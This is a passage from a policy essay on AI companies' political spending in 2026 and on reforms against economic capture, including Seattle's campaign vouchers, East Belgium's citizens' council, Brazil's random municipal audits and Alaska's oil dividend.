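The result also shows how obstacles to legislation can work against companies. NDTV Profit points out that blocking or weakening a federal bill is easier than passing one, so access to even a few lawmakers is useful to people who want no new rules. But the industry wanted Congress to act against the states, and the state laws remained in force while Congress did nothing. A company could benefit from federal inaction only if the states were inactive too, or if courts struck down their laws.

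### When companies depend on the government

The government can also capture AI companies, which need export licences for chips, permits for data centres and power lines, and often government contracts. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The Los Angeles Times reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration banned foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from using the company's most powerful model, which forced Anthropic to restrict access for everyone. Anthropic had also clashed with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models.

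Under these conditions, a political gift may be a way of buying protection. According to Campaign Legal Center, AI companies and executives gave millions of dollars for Trump's inauguration to win his favour. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the Brockmans gave $50 million over the 2026 election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million. These donors may have wanted to influence the government, agreed with it, or feared what it could do to their companies.

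Other countries offer clearer examples. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that when Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister of Italy, companies moved advertising to his television channels, especially those in heavily regulated industries. In Russia, a few businessmen had great influence over the government in the 1990s. In 2003 the authorities arrested the richest of them, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had funded opposition parties, and they later broke up his oil company. This led the other businessmen to stay out of opposition politics.

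Government control of AI companies could be more dangerous for citizens than the companies' influence on government. Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments had taken the profits from private companies. A ruler who could direct AI companies might get revenue, surveillance and administrative work from them without needing many people's cooperation. Private companies that can refuse the government offer some protection against this, even if their political spending is also a problem.

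### Whether public hostility defeated the money

Many voters disliked AI by the time they voted. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

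Public hostility lowered the power that each dollar buys, which is φ in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of captured democracy. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than the industry's spending. Donalds came out in favour of state regulation even though Leading the Future had spent $2 million on advertisements supporting him.

The election results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Democrats did well across the country and most of the prominent candidates who lost with Leading the Future's support were Republicans. Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, including Public First's, so opposing regulation was probably not why Leading the Future's Republicans lost. Advertising also rarely changes the outcome of general elections. Polls disagree about how much AI mattered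 to voters. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, while *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says that voters did not yet rank AI among their most important issues.

People may also stay engaged more easily in opposing a data centre next door than in opposing a clause in a federal standard. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028, and companies that do badly in elections can still lobby over details that few voters notice.

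Employees, as well as voters, restrained the donors. Brockman canceled his second $25 million gift after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected to his support for the group. OpenAI depends on those employees to build its models and would find it difficult to replace them. They would have less influence over its leaders if AI could do their work.

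## Reducing dependence on donors: Seattle's vouchers and East Belgium's citizens' council

American courts protect unlimited independent spending, so some reformers have tried to make politicians need donors less. This is one way to carry out the campaign finance reform that Drago and Laine call for. Seattle gives residents public money to pass on to candidates. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, chooses citizens by lottery to advise its parliament, so these citizens don't have to pay for a campaign.

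### How Seattle's vouchers work

In each regular city election, Seattle sends four $25 vouchers to residents, who can give them all to one candidate or divide them among several. The city then pays the campaigns for the vouchers they receive. To qualify for this money, candidates must collect signatures and $10 contributions from residents. They must also accept a spending cap and lower limits on private gifts, and take part in public debates.

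A property tax pays for the programme, which cost $5.65 million in 2025, according to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*. Candidates received $3.71 million, and the rest paid for printing, staff and outreach. In August 2025, 59% of voters chose to renew the tax for ten years and raise it from $3 million to about $4.5 million a year. The Seattle Mayor's Office (2025) estimated this would cost the median homeowner $12.20 a year.

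Most residents don't use their vouchers. In 2025 the city mailed about 517,000 packets, and 45,773 people returned at least one voucher, or about one person for every 11 packets. That is still a lot of people for local politics. *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* (Sundberg, 2025) reports that only 1.7% of adult residents gave to a candidate in 2015, before the vouchers existed.

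*The effects of public campaign funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) compared Seattle's council races with those in other large cities in Washington and California, before and after the voucher programme began. It estimated that vouchers increased total contributions by 53%, the number of donors by 350% and the number of candidates by 86%. Incumbents also lost more often. Private donations may have fallen, which would mean vouchers partly replaced money people would have given anyway, but this estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

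Only one city had vouchers, so the effects the study attributes to the programme could come from some other change in Seattle. For example, the city began electing most of its council by district in 2015, which may have encouraged more people to run. It is harder to think of another reason for the number of donors to more than quadruple.

### Who uses the vouchers

Researchers disagree about whether vouchers made donors more like the rest of the city. The sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that people who gave vouchers were younger and poorer than people who gave cash. They also found that the share of registered voters who gave vouchers or cash to local campaigns had reached nearly 10% by 2021, according to Sludge (2025).

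Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, followed 146,626 people who stayed on Seattle's electoral register from 2005 to 2021. Vouchers made every group more likely to give, but the increase was larger among groups that already gave more. The chance of giving rose by 2.5 percentage points more for white residents than for other residents. For every 100 new donors in the second-lowest tenth of incomes, there were about 117 in the second-highest tenth.

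Yorgason shows that poorer people who had given cash before 2017 often switched to vouchers, while richer donors kept giving cash. Voucher users could therefore be poorer than cash donors even though vouchers brought in slightly more rich people than poor ones. A lack of money was evidently not the only thing that had kept people from giving.

For economic capture, it matters more whether candidates still depend on a few large donors. A candidate with thousands of local donors, even fairly well-off ones, can displease any one of them without losing much money. *2025 Election Report* (Barnett, Grow and colleagues, 2026) shows that mayoral candidates raised 57% of their money in gifts of $400 or more in 2017, when they could not yet use vouchers, but only 28% in 2025. The share of contributors to citywide council candidates who lived outside Seattle fell from 32% in 2015 to less than 4%.

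### The money Seattle cannot limit

Seattle can cap what candidates who accept vouchers spend, but not what outsiders spend to help or defeat them. In 2025, outside groups spent $3.43 million on citywide races, slightly more than the $3.19 million that candidates in those races received in vouchers.

One rich donor could give as much as Seattle's whole voucher programme. In 2025 the city paid candidates $3.71 million from 148,412 vouchers, an amount that a donor could give a super PAC with a single cheque. Greg Brockman's $12.5 million gift to Leading the Future was nearly as large as the $13.8 million that Seattle had paid out through vouchers in all its elections since 2017. If all of the city's 505,000 registered voters had used all four vouchers, and the city had honoured them, candidates would have received $50.5 million. Leading the Future's main committee raised about that much in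 2025, mostly from four people.

Critics say that vouchers push big donors into independent spending. *In Seattle Elections, Dark Money Follows Competition, Not Democracy Vouchers* (Grimes, 2025) disputes this, reporting that such spending rose at least as fast in Oakland, San Diego and Spokane, which had no working voucher programme. It also cites a preliminary analysis by Heerwig that found no effect after accounting for how competitive the races were. Grimes works for the institute that led the design of Seattle's programme. Vouchers could still increase independent spending indirectly, by making races more competitive and so giving outside groups more reason to spend.

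The spending cap makes the problem worse. A candidate who faces heavy outside spending can ask the commission to lift the cap, but can then raise only more cash, not more vouchers. The commission lifted the cap for both mayoral candidates on 2 October 2025, about a month before the election, so any more money they raised had to come from private donors just as the race became most expensive.

A spending cap that is too low can also lead candidates to refuse public funding. In 2008 Barack Obama turned down a federal grant of about $84 million for his general-election campaign because accepting it would have limited his spending. No major-party presidential nominee has taken the grant since.

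Seattle could raise its cap from the start or let candidates redeem more vouchers once they are released from it. Giving candidates extra public money whenever outsiders spent against them would be riskier, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar Arizona scheme in 2011. WVPE's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) describes that ruling as one of several that have weakened campaign finance law.

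The 2025 race for mayor suggests that a candidate doesn't have to match all the money on the other side.

| | Katie Wilson | Bruce Harrell (incumbent) |
|---|---|---|
| Money from vouchers | $795,925 | $486,975 |
| Other contributions | $229,035 | $676,694 |
| Raised by a supporting PAC, as of about 1 October | $86,000 | more than $1 million |
| Votes in November | 138,931 | 136,920 |

The PAC figures come from Axios (2025). Wilson had never held office, and vouchers provided 78% of her campaign's money, so she would probably have struggled to compete without them. But Harrell used vouchers too, and progressive candidates did well across the city that year. In the 2023 council races, business and real-estate groups spent more than $1 million, and a consultant quoted in Axios' *How Seattle's democracy vouchers are working* (2023) said progressives had lost mainly because they couldn't compete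 financially.

### Attempts to limit outside money

In November 2024, Maine voters approved a law to stop anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates. The law challenges the reasoning of *SpeechNow*, the appeals court ruling that created super PACs. The Supreme Court has never reviewed that ruling (Bangor Daily News, 2025).

Equal Citizens (2025), which supports the limit, argues that the Supreme Court has long accepted limits on contributions as a way to prevent bribery. A gift to the group that pays for an independent advertisement might corrupt a politician even if the advertisement itself cannot. For example, a senator could promise her vote in return for a $1 million gift to a super PAC that supports her. In a 2015 case against Senator Robert Menendez, a federal judge accepted that such a gift could be a bribe, though the judge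 later threw out the related charges for lack of evidence.

A federal district court permanently blocked Maine's limit in July 2025, holding that *Citizens United* ruled it out. The limit was still blocked when an appeals court in Boston heard the case in July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*).

A month earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down limits on how much political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Invalidates Limits On Political Party Coordinated Expenditures*, the majority repeated the Court's view that governments may restrict campaign money only to prevent its exchange for political favours. They therefore may not restrict it to prevent economic capture. Supporters of Maine's law can still defend it, but only by arguing that it prevents bribery.

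Even if Maine wins, a rich person could give $5,000 to each of a hundred PACs or buy advertisements directly. The law also does not cover elections to Congress, where the AI industry has spent most heavily.

Jeff Mangan, who used to run Montana's campaign-finance office, proposed that the state stop giving corporations the power to spend money on politics. Corporations have only the powers that state law gives them, so he hoped to avoid *Citizens United* by changing those powers instead of restricting corporate speech. The state's attorney general rejected the first version in 2025 as legally insufficient for the ballot, and no such rule applied in the 2026 elections.

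Federal judges might see the proposal as making companies give up a constitutional right in exchange for a charter. The proposal would also leave individuals free to spend their own money, which is a serious gap because the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals, and Andreessen and Horowitz could do the same.

Narrower bans have had mixed results. Seattle forbids political spending by corporations with significant foreign ownership. Maine passed a similar law against companies influenced by foreign governments, but a federal court permanently blocked important parts of it in 2026 (Erikson 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*).

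### East Belgium's permanent citizens' council

East Belgium's parliament voted unanimously in February 2019 to set up a permanent system of citizens' assemblies. Earlier assemblies elsewhere had usually met once, on a subject politicians had picked, and then dissolved.

In East Belgium, a citizens' council of 24 people chooses subjects for separate citizens' assemblies. Parliament, the government, council members and residents who collect 100 signatures can all propose subjects. For each subject, an assembly of 25 to 50 people studies it over several weekends, questions experts and writes recommendations. The first assemblies discussed nursing care, inclusive schooling and affordable housing.

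To fill an assembly, officials write to randomly chosen residents aged 16 or over. Most people decline, so a second lottery among the volunteers balances the group by age, sex, education and place of residence. This cannot correct for interest in politics, and volunteers are probably more interested than other residents. Yorgason found much the same problem with free vouchers. A further lottery selects council members from people who have already sat in an assembly. They serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months.

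Parliament does not have to adopt the recommendations, but it must discuss them with the assembly in public, say what it intends to do about each one, and give reasons for any it rejects. A later meeting reviews what it has done.

Counting how often parliament did something it had previously opposed would measure the council's influence better than counting the recommendations it adopted. Parliament can agree to something the government already planned to do, or accept a general aim and do little about it. It may also lack the authority to act. For example, Belgium's federal government controls much of the funding for hospitals. Parliament must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation, which makes refusals easier to see but doesn't penalize them.

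President Emmanuel Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". But when its 150 members produced 149 proposals in 2020, he rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many others before they reached parliament. At their last meeting, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect. In 2017 it recommended ending the constitutional ban, and the following year 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. Politicians could have refused to hold the referendum, but they could hardly ignore its result.

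### Whether a lottery keeps money out

Vouchers reduce politicians' need for private money, but choosing members of an assembly by lottery removes it, because they have no campaign to pay for. A company also can't help a friendly candidate into the assembly, since nobody knows who will be in it until the draw. Members cannot stand for re-election to it, so they have no reason to please people who might fund them next time.

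The company could still try to bribe the members. Suppose it needs a majority of an assembly of 50 and offers 26 people $100,000 each. This would cost $2.6 million, about a third of what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores. But any one of the 26 could report it. If each had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, and they decided independently, the chance that all 26 would keep quiet is 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. Ancient Athens also chose its juries by lot, and a general reportedly bribed one in the late fifth century BC. The city later began assigning jurors to cases on the morning of the trial, so that nobody would know in advance whom to bribe.

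Lawful influence would be cheaper and safer than unlawful influence. Assembly members begin with little knowledge of the subject, so they depend on staff to choose the experts, write the briefings and run the discussions. Someone who influenced these choices could steer an assembly without speaking to its members. The danger is greater when the subject is AI, because so many of the experts work in the industry. Members can ask for other experts, but they may not know what the first ones left out.

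In East Belgium, lobbyists may find the citizens' council a better target than the assemblies. Council members serve longer, and a lobbyist who persuaded them to avoid a subject would not have to persuade an assembly about it.

Voters also can't remove assembly members who do a bad job. This matters little while the assembly only gives advice, because voters can still remove the politicians who accept or reject it. If its decisions were binding, citizens would need some other way to hold members responsible. Athens checked its officials' accounts when they left office and could prosecute them. Bad judgement is harder to prosecute than financial misconduct, and the threat of prosecution might make people refuse to serve.

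Companies would also try much harder to capture a stronger assembly, such as one that set the tax on AI profits for a large country. No company stands to gain or lose a fortune from the East Belgium council's advice about schools or nursing, so its experience can't tell us how well choosing members by lottery protects an assembly from the influence of money.

### Whether either reform would outlast the need for taxpayers

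A government funded mainly by revenue from AI could easily afford vouchers, and its citizens might need them more than Seattle's do now, because people without wages would have little money to give to candidates. But opposition candidates would then depend on money from the government they were trying to remove, and its leaders would have an obvious reason to stop funding the vouchers.

Politicians have abandoned vouchers even when governments still needed taxpayers. South Dakota's voters approved a voucher programme in 2016, and the legislature repealed it within three months, using an emergency clause that prevented a referendum. Oakland's voters approved one in 2022, but the city had not funded it by the time Seattle renewed its own. Seattle's programme has more protection because every current elected official there has used it. If they tried to end it, they would have to find other campaign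 money and face voters who had twice approved the tax. Because this protection comes from elections rather than the city's need for revenue, it could survive automation as long as elections remained fair.

East Belgium's council would be easier to abolish, since parliament created it with an ordinary law and it controls no money or officials of its own. Its members also lack the organisation that parties and unions can use to defend themselves. A government that no longer cared what citizens thought might not bother to abolish it, because it could let the meetings continue and give reasons for rejecting every recommendation.

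East Belgium offers one hopeful sign. Its politicians chose to consult residents more than the law required, even though its government raises almost no taxes of its own and gets most of its money from other Belgian governments. Direct dependence on local taxpayers cannot explain that choice. But the politicians still needed residents' votes, and Belgium as a whole still depended on those residents' taxes.

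## Brazil's audit lottery and the control of corruption

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to check how they spent federal funds. Audits target the theft of public money by officials, which neither campaign vouchers nor a citizens' council would stop. Economists have studied the programme closely because it chose municipalities at random, so audited and unaudited ones should otherwise have been alike.

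### How the lottery worked

Brazil's mayors run schools, clinics and sanitation largely with federal money, and they used to face little federal supervision. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government assigned a new agency, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), to audit them. The CGU picked municipalities at random in draws held alongside the national lottery, and it invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. It began with one municipality in each of 26 states and later drew about 60 at a time. The draws excluded the largest cities, but about 92% of municipalities were eligible.

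A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spent one or two weeks in each place. They compared receipts with the goods in storerooms, inspected building works and heard complaints from residents. The auditors were harder to bribe because they were hired through competitive examinations, earned good salaries and worked in teams. The CGU published a summary of their findings and sent the full report to prosecutors, the federal audit court and the local council.

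In São Francisco do Conde, Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for about nine kilometres of road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and had paid another firm R$1.8 million to do the work. The contractor had also given the mayor and his family an apartment.

### What voters did with the findings

Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities with first-term mayors who could run again. The audit came before the October 2004 elections in 205 of them and after the elections in the other 168. On average, an audit before the election made re-election 3.6 percentage points less likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

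But the effect depended on what the auditors found. If they reported two violations, an audit before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from about 41%. If they reported three, the chance fell by almost 14 points. A clean report slightly raised it. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only the mayors who exceeded that level.

Few people in small towns read newspapers, so local radio mattered a great deal. The figures below are Ferraz and Finan's estimates for all 373 municipalities. They show how much an audit before the vote changed a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points.

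| Violations reported | No local AM station | One local AM station |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | +17 |
| 1 | −5 | +6 |
| 2 | −4 | −5 |
| 3 | −4 | −16 |

In towns without a local radio station, mayors did about equally well in elections whatever the auditors found. Opponents could also publicize the findings themselves. In Viçosa, Alagoas, a challenger showed the auditors' report on a large screen in the town centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

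These estimates are less certain than the random choice of towns to audit might suggest. The overall effect of each additional violation is only marginally significant, and only after excluding 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Radio stations also were not randomly assigned to towns. The result for radio remained after Ferraz and Finan controlled for income, literacy and population density, but towns with stations could differ in other ways.

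### Why mayors stole less afterwards

By February 2015 the CGU had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, 272 of which had been audited more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, used these repeat audits to test whether audits had a lasting effect. Within each lottery from 2006 to 2013, they compared municipalities facing their first audit with those that had already had one. Auditors found about 8% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities, but no clear reduction in ordinary mismanagement.

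That is a modest improvement. The average municipality received about R$15 million a year in federal transfers, and in a sample of audit reports, officials had diverted about 30% of the money audited. A past audit saved roughly R$355,000 of the R$4.5 million that would otherwise have gone missing. Corruption also fell by 7.5% for each neighbouring municipality that had been audited, but only where a local AM station could report the news. According to a blog that Avis and colleagues cite, the mayor of one municipality left town by plane after the radio announced the arrest of a neighbouring mayor in Maranhão.

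His fear was reasonable, because a past audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20%, mostly in places with their own court district. Mayors in their second term, who could not run again, seem to have reduced corruption about as much as mayors who still had to face voters. Using a model of mayors' choices, Avis and colleagues estimated that 72% of the reduction came from fear of legal penalties and 28% from fear of losing votes. Replacing corrupt mayors with honest ones contributed less than 1%, partly because few of the mayors in the sample had won re-election after an audit.

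The exact split depends on the model's assumptions, and the simpler comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a larger role for voters. But the split is consistent with the earlier study. Voters could punish a mayor only once, at an election, and only if they heard about the report, while prosecutors could act at any time.

To deter corruption, the timing of audits also had to be unpredictable. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where the government audited municipalities on a regular schedule. Reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the improvement later disappeared.

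### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared government audits with monitoring by residents in an experiment on more than 600 village road projects. The villages were in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Projects normally had a 4% chance of being audited, but some randomly chosen villages were told in advance that an audit was certain. Others were made to involve more residents in checking the work. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with what the village claimed to have spent.

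Without the extra audits, about 24% of the reported money was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by eight percentage points, or about a third. Involving residents made little difference on average. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that residents' involvement reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A labourer who doesn't get his wages has a strong reason to complain, but when gravel is missing, people are tempted to leave complaining to others.

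Olken's effect is larger than the one in Brazil, but the two studies measured different things. Olken compared audits that were certain with audits that were unlikely. In Brazil, all the municipalities in a state faced the same risk in each draw, and only their past experience of audits differed. A 2009 experiment in Brazil was closer to Olken's. The CGU warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them within a year, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

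Even a guaranteed audit reduced the missing money by only about a third. Olken thought this was partly because auditors mostly found sloppy procedures, which seldom led to punishment. He also found that officials facing an audit gave more project jobs to their relatives, which was harder to punish than stealing gravel.

### Why anti-corruption reforms often fail

Both programmes relied on somebody above the mayor or village head who wanted honest spending. In *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail* (2013), Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell argue that many countries have no such person. They interviewed people in Kenya and Uganda, where reformers had set up the usual anti-corruption agencies and laws with little success. Ministers, judges and police chiefs often profited from corruption. Ordinary people condemned it but still paid bribes, because someone who refused could lose a permit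 or a hospital bed without making the system more honest.

A simple example shows why small reforms can have no lasting effect. Suppose a bribe is worth 10 to a clerk, and getting caught would cost her 40. She gains by taking it unless the chance of getting caught is at least 25%. If only her colleagues can catch her and 5% of them would report her, she takes the bribe. If an ethics course raises that share to 15%, she still takes it, and the newly honest clerks forgo 10 each time for no visible benefit, so they may soon go back to taking bribes. If 30% would report her, she refuses, and so do the other clerks. Outside auditors who caught a quarter of all bribes would have the same effect, even if none of her colleagues reported her.

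This helps explain how Brazil's programme could work even though auditors found corruption in almost three-quarters of the municipalities that Ferraz and Finan studied. The CGU came from outside the municipality and did not depend on the mayor. But the politicians who controlled the federal government did not face random audits. In 2005 a scandal broke over payments from Lula's party to members of Congress in return for their support, and in 2012 the Supreme Court convicted 25 people, including his former chief of staff.

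Countries have escaped widespread corruption before. In the introduction to Dædalus' *Anticorruption* (2018), Robert Rotberg points out that Canada's first prime minister openly took bribes in return for railway contracts, yet Canada now ranks among the least corrupt countries in the world. He mostly credits determined leaders. Rothstein gives more credit to reforms that had another purpose. In the Nordic countries, free public schooling gave citizens a stake in a public sector that worked, and so a reason to oppose corruption. If AI weakened governments' incentive to educate people, it could also weaken that reason.

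### How enforcement depends on the executive

A government can weaken its auditors without abolishing them. The CGU held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, depending on the federal budget. In 2015 it replaced the original programme with one that chose many municipalities by estimated risk and only some by lottery. The following year a new president, Michel Temer, folded the agency into a ministry of transparency. Its first minister resigned within three weeks, after a recording emerged of him criticising the investigation into bribery at Petrobras, the state oil company.

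In 2021 Brazil's Congress changed the law on misconduct in public office to require proof of intent, where gross negligence had sometimes been enough. Some mayors probably deserved better protection from prosecution over honest mistakes. But the convictions that Avis and colleagues counted were under this law, so the change weakened the legal threat that seems to have done most to restrain mayors.

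In the United States, the president changed enforcement in 2025 without a new law. In January Donald Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who look for fraud and waste inside federal departments. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. A federal judge ruled in September that the firings were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors because Trump could give notice and fire them again. In 1981 Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited, though he later reappointed some of them.

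In February 2025 Trump paused new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials, because he said it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed them in June under new guidelines. These gave priority to bribery that involved drug cartels or harmed American companies, and required a senior official to approve each new investigation. Companies that pay bribes still run some risk of prosecution, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges and a later president may want them to.

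The department also ordered prosecutors to drop a bribery case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, arguing that it interfered with his work on immigration and crime. At least seven prosecutors resigned over the order. Their resignations did not prevent a judge from dismissing the case in April, but they let the public know that experienced lawyers thought the order was improper.

Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Corruption* (2025) warns that such decisions can be self-reinforcing. When politicians interfere with prosecutors and weaken oversight bodies, people who used to obey the rules may conclude that others no longer do. In the clerk example, the chance of getting caught falls below 25%, and an office that was honest last year becomes corrupt.

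### AI as an auditor

AI could make audits much cheaper. Brazil already uses a system called Alice, which the CGU developed and the federal audit court adopted. It scans new tender documents and alerts auditors to possible problems, such as requirements that few companies could meet.

Software of this kind might have caught a tender that Ferraz and Finan describe in Caculé, Bahia. The municipality limited bids for a sports complex to companies with R$100,000 in capital and a particular quality certificate. Only one company qualified, and it had been paying kickbacks to the mayor. But software that reads documents would have had more trouble in Capelinha, Minas Gerais, where officials used fake receipts to claim they had bought R$166,000 of medical supplies. The receipts could have looked normal. Auditors also checked the stock records and found no sign that the goods had arrived.

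AI can also help choose where to send human auditors. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to predict corruption from Brazilian municipal budgets. They estimated that the same number of audits would find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities if auditors followed the model's predictions instead of a lottery.

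But the model was trained on the results of the lottery. If the CGU audited only the places the model flagged, it would stop learning about the others, and mayors could discover which budget patterns led to audits and avoid them. A lottery also protects the auditors from political pressure in a way that a model with secret workings does not, because a president cannot spare his allies if everyone can watch the draw. The government could keep most of the benefit by using predictions for some audits and a public lottery for the rest.

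False alarms would give whoever controls the system a different kind of power. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 contracts are corrupt, and that the software flags 90% of the corrupt ones and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,800 corrupt contracts and 4,900 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. If investigators had time for only 500 cases, somebody would have to choose which ones. A government could damage a rival's reputation just by announcing that the software had flagged one of the rival's contracts. It could also investigate only its opponents and bring only genuine cases against them, which would be much harder to criticise.

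Governments can also switch the software off. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese system called Zero Trust had helped catch 8,721 officials by comparing records such as bank accounts and property transfers, but that many local governments had since stopped using it, partly because officials were uncomfortable with it.

Letting people outside the government run their own checks is safer. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie, which searched the published expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious payments and posted them on Twitter. No minister could tell Rosie's developers whom to investigate, but the developers depended on Congress to publish the claims and could not prosecute anyone.

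Using AI auditors would also remove a safeguard that comes with employing people, who can refuse an order and expose it. The prosecutors who resigned over the Adams case made the order to drop it public and politically damaging. Software given the same instruction would stop flagging the case, and perhaps only the person who gave the instruction would know.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would make tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people obtain documents from a government website. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so he controlled the system that was supposed to prevent corruption in contracts his own government awarded. The government did not explain how it would prevent manipulation or who would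 check Diella's decisions.

Even an incorruptible judge of bids would prevent only some of the corruption in public contracts. An official could write the requirements to suit one company before Diella received any bids, or accept poor work from the winner.

Human investigators soon got more results. In December 2025 the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella were under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Prosecutors had also accused the deputy prime minister of interfering in tenders for major road projects, which she denied. SPAK, a special prosecution office that Albania had created in 2019 with strong encouragement from the European Union and the United States, brought the cases. It could pursue senior members of Rama's government because it did not answer to him.

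Scandals like these may do harm even when prosecutors do their job. Eduardo Rivera, Enrique Seira and Saumitra Jha, in research cited by Democracy Action Lab, found that major corruption scandals reduced people's support for democracy, especially when the leaders involved had a reputation for fighting corruption. A government that promises perfect tenders may therefore damage that support more when it fails than one that promised less.

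### Influence that breaks no law

Auditors can identify a violation only if a rule forbids the conduct. In 2024 the US Supreme Court narrowed one such rule in *Snyder v. United States*. An Indiana mayor had taken $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city bought about $1.1 million of trucks from it. The Court held that the federal bribery law in the case did not cover rewards that officials accept after an official act without having agreed to them beforehand. State or local rules may still forbid such payments, but whether a payment is a federal crime can depend on when the two sides agreed to it.

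Brazil's auditors would have no reason to object to most campaign spending and lobbying, because it is well within the law. The bus makers in the earlier example also acted legally when they wrote their own brake standard.

Software can still expose some of this influence. In 2019 *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity compared the wording of American state bills with model bills written by companies and interest groups. They found that over eight years, legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from these models, and more than 2,100 had become law. AI could make such searches faster and find borrowed ideas even when the wording had changed.

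But copying a lobbyist's bill is legal, so prosecutors can't act on the results. Only voters can punish the legislators responsible, and in Avis and colleagues' model, fear of voters accounted for little more than a quarter of the effect of Brazil's audits.

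## Alaska's oil dividend and proposals to share AI income

Audits protect public money from theft but don't determine who is entitled to it. If AI did most paid work, people would need another source of income, and several proposals would give every citizen a legal right to a share of the income from AI. Such claims can fail, as they did when Japan's government replaced the samurai's stipends with bonds. Alaska's oil dividend has lasted longer than most. The state has paid residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982, even though its elected governments often wanted to use the money for something else.

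### How Alaska's fund works

In 1976, shortly before the state began receiving large oil revenues, Alaska's voters amended their constitution to require that at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar state revenue be saved in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but may not spend it without another constitutional amendment.

The fund's income has much weaker protection. The Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) that the amendment sends this income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law", so the legislature can decide what to do with it. In 1980 legislators chose to pay dividends that rose with each person's years of residence. The US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newer residents unequally, and the first payments, in 1982, were a flat $1,000 each.

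An ordinary law set the dividend formula. The state added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21% of the total, and divided half of that equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion a year, 625,000 eligible residents would receive $4,200 each.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began in 1982. The dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Perhaps some people worked less while the extra spending created jobs for others. The study is good evidence that a modest payment doesn't make people stop working, but it doesn't show the effect of a payment large enough to live on.

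### How politicians reduced the dividend

In 2016, after falling oil prices had left Alaska with a large deficit, the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the usual formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. An override required the votes of three-quarters of all legislators, but the legislature did not vote on one, and each resident received $1,022. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that he had made the cut to preserve future dividends.

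One serving and two former legislators sued. They argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the dividend law transfer the money automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The court disagreed. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The court held that the 1976 amendment's exception to this rule covered only money going into the fund, so dividends needed a yearly appropriation like any other spending.

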